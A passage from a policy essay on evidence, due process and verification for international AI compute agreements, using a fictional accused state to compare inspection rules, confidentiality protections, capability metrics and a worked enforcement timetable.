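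Under certification, investigators would instead have to establish whether Norland has a competent regulator and enforces its rules. Much of the evidence would be in Norland's laws, licences and budgets, so nobody would need to risk their safety to supply it. A state that wants a certificate also has a reason to cooperate. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, and a government with an excellent regulator could also have a secret military project.

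Trager and colleagues outlined an institution rather than drafting a treaty, so they left open how a state would contest a refusal to certify it. The task force they cite lets a country comment on drafts of a report before its members adopt it. A certifying body could do the same, though no government has set one up.

### What the evidence could show

Most recent research concerns how to detect a violation, not who should judge it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements on the assumption that states would put serious resources into cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), from RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three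 rely on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

Adding independent checks makes cheating harder but false alarms more likely. In an invented example, each of six independent methods has a 50 per cent chance of catching a real violation in a given year and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly implicating an innocent state. If one alarm is enough to accuse, the body misses fewer than 2 per cent of violations, but an innocent state faces an 11 per cent chance of a false accusation each year. If two alarms are required, that chance falls below 1 per cent, but the body misses 11 per cent of violations. The body could ask questions after one alarm and require more before making a finding.

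| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who received how many chips, and where they should be | What anyone computed on them, or where smuggled chips went |
| Power and satellite data | A large site and roughly how hard it is working | Whether it is training a new model or running an old one |
| Training logs | The code, data and computation of a declared run | Undeclared runs, or by themselves whether the operator altered the logs |
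| Inspections | The equipment and connections on the day | Work that ended, and left no trace, before the inspectors came |
| Whistleblowers | A project's purpose and any hidden sites | Whether the person is mistaken, resentful or working for a rival |
| National intelligence | Secret purchases, orders and conversations | How reliable it is, if nobody else may examine the source |

The MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so chip records are fairly good evidence against a large violation. But the same chips could pass 10²², the level that requires approval, in about a week. Norland could therefore break the approval rule with chips it was allowed to own, and the records wouldn't reveal it.

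Electricity records alone could not prove that Norland broke the agreement, because a site could draw a similar amount of power whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. A site that draws 10 megawatts, which is small for a modern data centre, could run roughly 7,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would reach 10²⁴ operations in about four days, before Norland's five days to reply had run out, which is a good argument for quick deadlines.

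Inspectors could learn more from the cables, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Under Article VII, they could also rerun declared work to see whether it matches the logs. The operator can't easily fake the result of a rerun, but this check would not reveal a run that Norland never declared.

Witnesses risk reprisals, as in other inquiries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that probably hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. If only twenty engineers knew about a secret project, even a summary that named nobody could identify the one who described it. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and anonymous reporting channels, but it also lets a researcher's home government sit in on interviews. An engineer's denial in front of her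 own officials would prove very little.

Article X allows the technical body to reveal whistleblowers' identities only when strictly necessary. It also requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese violation, the second rule could send her report to the government she was accusing, and the article doesn't specify which rule prevails. Norland has no similar right to see the evidence, so a smaller accused state might get very little while the two most powerful parties get full disclosure.

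Intelligence agencies usually share information on the condition that recipients don't pass it on. The technical body might therefore receive an intercepted order that it could not show to Norland or describe in any detail. The IAEA had a similar problem with documents on Iran's nuclear work.

Unusually, the accused state may want secrecy as much as its accusers do, because rivals could learn from its logs how to build better models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encountered a similar concern when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted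 material. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily, whereas a government facing sanctions would probably redact more and dispute every interpretation.

### What to measure

Even complete evidence settles a case only if everyone agrees on what the limit measures. FLOP are fairly easy to define, but they are an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, so after two years a developer could match a model's ability with a ninth of the operations. Their draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change can stand for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Such a change could turn a training run that Norland had lawfully planned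 into a violation.

Caputo (2025) raised a related problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Most planned rules assumed that AI improves through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. But companies were starting to get better results by letting models reason longer before answering.

In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed measuring the model instead of the computation. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have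 a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The proposal is a reasonable start to a conversation, but nobody could judge a violation under it with those gaps.

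Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game loss, and that a limit based on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

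OpenAI's data support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that progress. Scores then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so pretraining still matters. Mowshowitz considers perplexity useful as one measure among several, which seems right.

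The scores are also hard to compare. Faisal (2026) says in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two published curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Suppose that Norland's model has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average four characters, while its neighbour's model has a loss of 2.4 per token and its tokens average five. Norland's loss is lower per token, but its neighbour's is lower per character, at 0.48 compared with 0.50. If the minimum loss allowed were 2.2 per token, Norland would be in breach and its neighbour would not, even though the neighbour's model is slightly ahead per character.

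Scoring per character would fix that example, but inspectors would also have to test both models on the same text. A developer trying to stay within the limit would want a worse score, so it might train its model to do badly on that kind of text. Inspectors would therefore have to keep the test secret from the state they were accusing and still persuade it that the test was fair.

### The rights of companies under the EU AI Act

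Model providers in the EU already have many of the protections that the draft treaties lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. But the provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, a provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months. MIRI's draft also relies on a threshold and a presumption, but gives the accused state no similar chance to rebut the presumption.

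When the European Commission asks a provider for documents, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. Before it orders a provider to change or withdraw a model, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

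These rights protect companies, not states, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A government accused of running a secret training project could not rely on these rights. It might also have to answer for a private company on its territory, using logs that only the company holds. Under MIRI's draft, Norland would have five days to respond, which is half the time the EU normally allows a company to answer for itself, or less once weekends are counted.

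## Which protections could transfer to AI agreements

No published proposal for an AI agreement includes all the protections that accused states have received elsewhere. The suggestions below are inferences from how other treaties have worked, unless the text names a source.

An AI agreement would raise some unusual problems. Norland, the fictional accused state, could delete or move much of the evidence within hours, and would want to keep the rest secret from competitors. A private company might have done the training. Most people who understand the evidence well have worked for an AI developer or a government. The witnesses may be engineers whose employer is under investigation.

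### Giving notice without losing the evidence

A UN commission can usually write to a government weeks before a visit, because craters and graves are hard to remove. The same notice would fail for AI, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under half an hour.

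Even the rules for surprise inspections may be too slow for AI agreements. Under the chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors carrying out a challenge inspection first secure the site and watch its exits, but the accused state can keep them from going in for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. In that time, a data centre with 7,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The state might also delete files without leaving the kind of residue that chemical weapons tend to leave.

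MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, cuts the wait to 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site. But data mostly leaves by cable, so inspectors would also need to control the site's outside connections. If the neighbour first asks Norland for clarification, Norland has up to five days to remove evidence before anyone requests an inspection.

Notice can still work if Norland receives it when inspectors reach the site, together with an order to preserve all files. The notice should name the site, the dates and the rule Norland may have broken. The company would then compute a short digital fingerprint of its logs and give it to the inspectors. The fingerprint can't prove that the logs were accurate to begin with, but inspectors could use it to detect any later change.

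The company needs its own notice and chance to reply, because its interests may differ from the government's. The company might say that officials ordered the run, while the officials say the company deceived them. The body should therefore decide separately whether the run took place and whether Norland ordered it, knew of it or failed to supervise the company.

International inspectors may have no power over AI companies. The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, cannot make a private AI company submit its model evaluations for review, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. An AI agreement would have to require each state to pass laws that let inspectors in and punish companies for destroying evidence.

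### Testing secret evidence

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch showed an accused country all the information it considered. Full disclosure would not work for AI agreements, because both sides have secrets. The accused country's logs could help its accuser build a better model, and the accuser's evidence could reveal its sources, such as an engineer or an intercepted phone line.

Some people think AI companies' secrets are a weaker obstacle to inspections than governments claim. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and logs. It argues that rivals would learn little they couldn't already get, since staff change jobs and states can steal the rest. That may be true of the two largest powers, but it is less convincing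 for a small state with weaker spies. An inspector who can read everything would also learn more than even a good spy.

Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres apart from other data centres and military sites, which could reduce the problem because inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

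The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for showing secret evidence to an accused AI company. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A company facing a fine receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company can read nearly the whole file unredacted, in some cases only at the Commission's offices.

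These outsiders cannot be employees of the company and may not tell it what they have read. If they join the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it. They have a week to ask for a redacted copy of a particular document for the company to see. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, and it does not show them its internal papers.

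This arrangement could transfer with one change. Norland would choose its experts from a list both governments had cleared in advance, because vetting someone after a complaint would take too long. An expert who knows how data centres work may notice a wrong assumption that a lawyer would miss. But if the decisive evidence is an intercepted order that even this expert is not allowed to see, the body should not base a finding on it.

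The engineer who reported the run needs more protection than the documents do. Investigators could use her message to decide where to look and then rely on the evidence they find there. Norland would then not need her name to defend itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues also makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation in itself, which gives Norland a reason to leave her alone.

Chemical companies have secret processes too. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for the information they need and should remove as little confidential material as possible. They can leave sensitive papers locked up at the site, and their reports contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

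Most of this would transfer unchanged, except for the timing of staff clearances. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. An AI body with the same rule would have to give notice and clear its staff before any complaint. It would also need stronger protection against leaks. The OPCW can discipline staff and has a commission for disputes about confidentiality, but the organisation is not liable for a breach. Punishment would do little for a company whose model weights had leaked, because the thief would have the finished product. The weights should therefore never leave the site.

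The World Trade Organization (WTO) has handled valuable secrets in disputes between governments over aid to Boeing and Airbus. The panels judging these disputes adopted extra procedures for business confidential information and highly sensitive business information. Approved people read the most sensitive documents on locked-down computers in secure rooms. The published report in one Boeing case, the WTO's *United States* (2019), leaves out both kinds of information.

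Companies will not supply evidence unless they trust the system that protects it. Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada told the WTO that private firms would not let governments disclose the firms' secrets without enough assurance of confidentiality.

The WTO's approach needs changing for AI agreements because it lets the opposing government's representatives see the accused state's secrets. That is tolerable if the opposing government only wants to win a trade case, but in an AI dispute it may be running its own AI project. Neutral experts should therefore read the accused state's logs and tell the opposing government only their conclusions, though that government would then have to trust the experts. The WTO's rules also let a panel ask a group of experts for a written report on a technical question, and an AI body could do the same.

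**Cryptographic proofs.** Norland could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince inspectors that a precise claim about its data is true without showing them the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step procedure in which an auditor uses such a proof to check how well a secret model performs.

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and an acceptable range of scores.
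2. The company sends a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts. Because the weights are already fixed, the company can't adapt the model to the test.
4. The company runs the model and sends the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks that the proof matches the commitment and that the score is within the range.

For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations that Liang and colleagues timed took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to check. However, the proof shows what a model can do but not how the company trained it. Norland could also submit a weaker model and keep the real one on another disk, or train the model to do badly on the kind of text Norland expected.

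Proving the training itself is much harder. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the same hardware would need about eleven years to prove a four-day training run. More chips would shorten that, but 1,000 times the computing is still far too much for a routine check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on such proofs as an effort to "formalize and prototype" them.

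Xia and colleagues mention a faster method, secure areas inside chips, but it requires trust in the chip's maker. China might reasonably refuse to accept a finding that it had broken a treaty if the finding depended on an American company's chip. Inspectors can also rerun only parts of a job from the logs, which takes less computation but can miss something in the parts they skip.

None of these methods can prove that Norland did no other training elsewhere. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". The claim that a model scored 2.1 on particular texts fits that description, unlike the claim that Norland has no secret project. For now, inspectors who can see the logs at the site are more useful than cryptography.

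### Stopping a run before anyone knows who is right

The best argument against long procedures is that an AI violation could become dangerous before they finish. For example, a model could be ready within days when the hearing is ten weeks away.

Courts handle similar emergencies with provisional measures, temporary orders that protect people or evidence until the judges decide the case. The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya in January 2020, nearly seven years before it found that Myanmar had committed genocide. To issue such an order, the court requires that the rights in question are plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm, but it does not need proof of a violation.

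An AI body could likewise order a temporary halt while it takes longer to reach its finding. The European Commission already has a similar power over companies. Under the July regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning the evidence seems sufficient at first sight.

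CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the draft of this power gave providers no right to be heard. It also asked the Commission to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final article doesn't mention a hearing. CCIA Europe is right that a company should have one, but in an emergency it can come a few days after the order. Evidence of an immediate risk may be too much to ask, because nobody knows exactly what a half-trained model will be able to do.

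To order a temporary halt, a judge should need only an urgent risk and reasonable suspicion of a violation. This standard can be low because a mistaken halt does fairly little harm. Companies save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume where they stopped. If wrongly stopping a run for ten days does a quarter as much harm as letting a dangerous one continue, then under the harm formula used earlier for standards of proof, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above 20 per cent.

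A halt can also be limited to training. Training needs faster connections than running a finished model does, so inspectors could replace the fast cables with slower ones and let Norland's company continue to serve its customers.

A finding of violation should require clear and convincing evidence, because it may lead to sanctions or the loss of chips. Once the halt and continued monitoring have dealt with the immediate danger, the finding mainly decides whether Norland deserves a penalty. This weakens the objection that the standard should be lower because a missed violation might be catastrophic. If the evidence is too weak for a finding, the body can still keep inspectors at the site.

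A temporary halt could become unfair if it never ends. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can pause an approved training run until it considers the run safe, with no time limit. A halt should instead lapse unless judges renew it after hearing Norland.

People may also mistake the halt for a verdict. In 2024, after the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures in South Africa's case against Israel, many news reports said that the court had found genocide plausible. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later told the BBC that the court had not decided this. A body that judges AI agreements should state in the order itself that it has not found a violation.

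A neighbouring country could use false complaints to slow down a competitor. MIRI's draft agreement limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, but stopping a company's chips 20 times could still ruin it. An agreement could instead require the accuser to pay for the lost time if it knew its complaint was false. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, stopping 7,000 chips for ten days would cost about $3.4 million, which is enough to discourage a frivolous accusation but not a serious one.

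Military force should never count as a provisional measure, because nobody can reverse it.

A right to reply to draft findings would transfer almost unchanged, because engineers can often correct a technical mistake quickly. The EU's first draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*), and the final regulation gives them at least 21. Three weeks seems reasonable for a state too, provided the body can order a halt in the meantime. MIRI's draft allows five days, which is enough for a first explanation but not for a reply to a detailed technical report.

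### Experts without a stake in the result

The rule that investigators must be impartial would transfer unchanged, but it would be hard to find enough people who meet it. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, according to Scher and colleagues, but the people who know the most about large training runs are the far smaller technical staff of the leading companies. Many of them own shares in their employer, and an expert from a competing company could profit if Norland's company had to stop. University researchers may depend on the leading companies for grants or computing time, and government scientists answer to states that may be Norland's rivals.

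Under MIRI's draft, both the inspected and the accusing state must approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of people each state accepts. That gives the inspected state a say, but also lets it refuse everyone. A better rule would let each state strike out a few names when the body draws up the list. The inspectors would then be chosen by lot from the remaining names.

The European Commission considers whether its experts share ownership, management or staff with AI providers, and whether they have had contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and a company can object to them in writing. But the Commission itself decides on the objection, and may dismiss an expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. In commercial arbitration, justifiable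 doubts about an arbitrator are enough to support a challenge.

An AI body should use the arbitration test and let somebody outside the case decide. Twelve months seems too short, since a researcher may still own shares in a company she left three years ago. Researchers should have to sell any shares in AI companies before joining the list, and stay out of cases involving a former employer or its direct competitors.

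If this excludes too many people, the body can reduce its need for them. An expert who knows how to build the most advanced models can help judge how dangerous a model is, but someone who manages data centres for weather forecasting can count chips, read logs and check a company's electricity bill. The people who make the final decision need not be AI experts either. They could be judges with technical advisers, as long as Norland can read the advice and respond to it.

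### Independent judges and a deadline for review

Separating investigators from judges would also work for AI agreements without much change. An independent panel would sit between the inspectors and the governments, as suggested earlier for treaty bodies. In MIRI's draft, the council instead decides whether there was a violation and chooses the response, and the United States and China each have a veto on the council. Those two governments would probably resist an independent panel more than any other protection on this list. They might accept it if they kept their veto over sanctions and gave up only the power to block a finding.

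Reviews need a strict deadline because AI develops so quickly that a decision after several years would be almost worthless to the company. Either side should be able to ask for a review. A second panel could consider new evidence, unfair procedure and serious mistakes, and decide within 60 days. The EU regulation similarly allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

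### An undeclared training run, day by day

Suppose Norland has joined an agreement that requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁴ operations. On day 0 its neighbour complains that a company in Norland is secretly training a large model. The table gives one possible timetable, though no source proposes all of it.

| Day | Step | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complaint, temporary halt, and notice at the site | Author's suggestion |
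| 1 | Inspectors enter | 24-hour limit in MIRI's draft |
| 3 | Judges hear Norland on the halt | Author's suggestion |
| 10 | The halt lapses unless judges renew it | Author's suggestion |
| 14 | Norland receives the draft findings and evidence | Author's date; disclosure as under the EU regulation |
| 35 | Norland's reply is due | 21-day minimum in the EU regulation |
| 42 | Hearing on the evidence | Author's suggestion |
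| 56 | Panel's finding | Author's suggestion |
| 86 | Last day to request a review | Author's suggestion |
| 146 | Deadline for the review | Author's suggestion |

On day 0, the neighbour has satellite heat measurements showing that a data centre with 7,000 H100s has been busy for six days, and a message from an engineer who works there. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips could have done 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The satellite can't show whether they were training a model, and the engineer may be mistaken, but together the two sources justify reasonable suspicion. A judge on duty orders the company to stop training and preserve its files. Inspectors deliver the order at the gate and control the site's outside connections.

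**Days 1 to 10.** The inspectors enter, take fingerprints of the logs and replace the fast cables. On day 3, Norland tells three other judges that the chips were mostly answering customers' questions. The judges keep the halt in place because nobody has checked the logs yet. By day 10, the inspectors have equipment at the site that would detect a new run, so the judges let the halt lapse but keep the model's saved weights under seal.

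**Day 14.** According to the draft findings, the logs show two days of training, and the inspectors have rerun parts of it to confirm this. Customer records account for another day and a half, which leaves two and a half days unexplained. If the chips were training then too, they trained for four and a half days in total and did 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the limit.

**Day 35.** Norland's outside expert has noticed that the inspectors assumed the chips ran at 40 per cent speed. The company's maintenance records show that a faulty network switch held them to 33 per cent. At that speed, four and a half days of training comes to only 0.89 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspectors reconnect the faulty switch, repeat part of the run and also measure 33 per cent.

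Between days 42 and 56, after a hearing, the panel finds no clear and convincing evidence of an undeclared run above the limit. It also finds that the company failed to keep the complete records the agreement requires, and it orders a year of monitoring. If the panel had published its draft without asking for a reply, it might have accused Norland of a serious violation because of one wrong number.

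**Days 86 to 146.** The neighbour requests a review on the last possible day. It has discovered that the company bought 1,500 more chips, which would put the total back above the limit. Delivery papers show that the chips arrived three weeks after the run, so the reviewers uphold the finding.

### How each view would change the timetable

Supporters of court-like protections, flexible inquiry and agreed procedures would handle the same complaint differently. The dates below are again the author's estimates.

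| | Court-like protections | Flexible inquiry | Agreed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Day 3, after a hearing | Day 0, until the investigators are satisfied | Day 0, under powers in the treaty |
| Norland's access to evidence | The whole file, through cleared experts | A summary | Whatever the treaty specifies |
| Norland's reply | Day 84 | Day 21 | Day 35 |
| Finding | Day 112 | Day 28 | Day 56 |
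| Review | Day 202 | None, but the investigators can correct mistakes | Day 146 |

The court-like version gives Norland ten weeks to reply, as the Kyoto rules did on their ordinary track, and leaves more time to prepare for the hearing. The longer timetable is acceptable for the finding but risky for the halt. In three days, 7,000 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed can do about 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so a run already under way could finish before the judges met. At a minimum, a judge would have to order the company on day 0 to preserve its files.

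Under flexible inquiry, the public would have an answer in four weeks, and the engineer would be safer because Norland would see only a summary. But the summary might not mention the assumed speed, and Norland would have seven days to find the mistake, so the investigators would probably publish the wrong total.

The agreed procedure has the same dates as the first timetable, but both states would find it harder to reject the result because they would have helped write the rules and choose the panel. However, all of this depends on Norland having signed the treaty. If it had refused, the neighbour would have only its satellite measurements and the engineer's message, with no right to send inspectors to the site.
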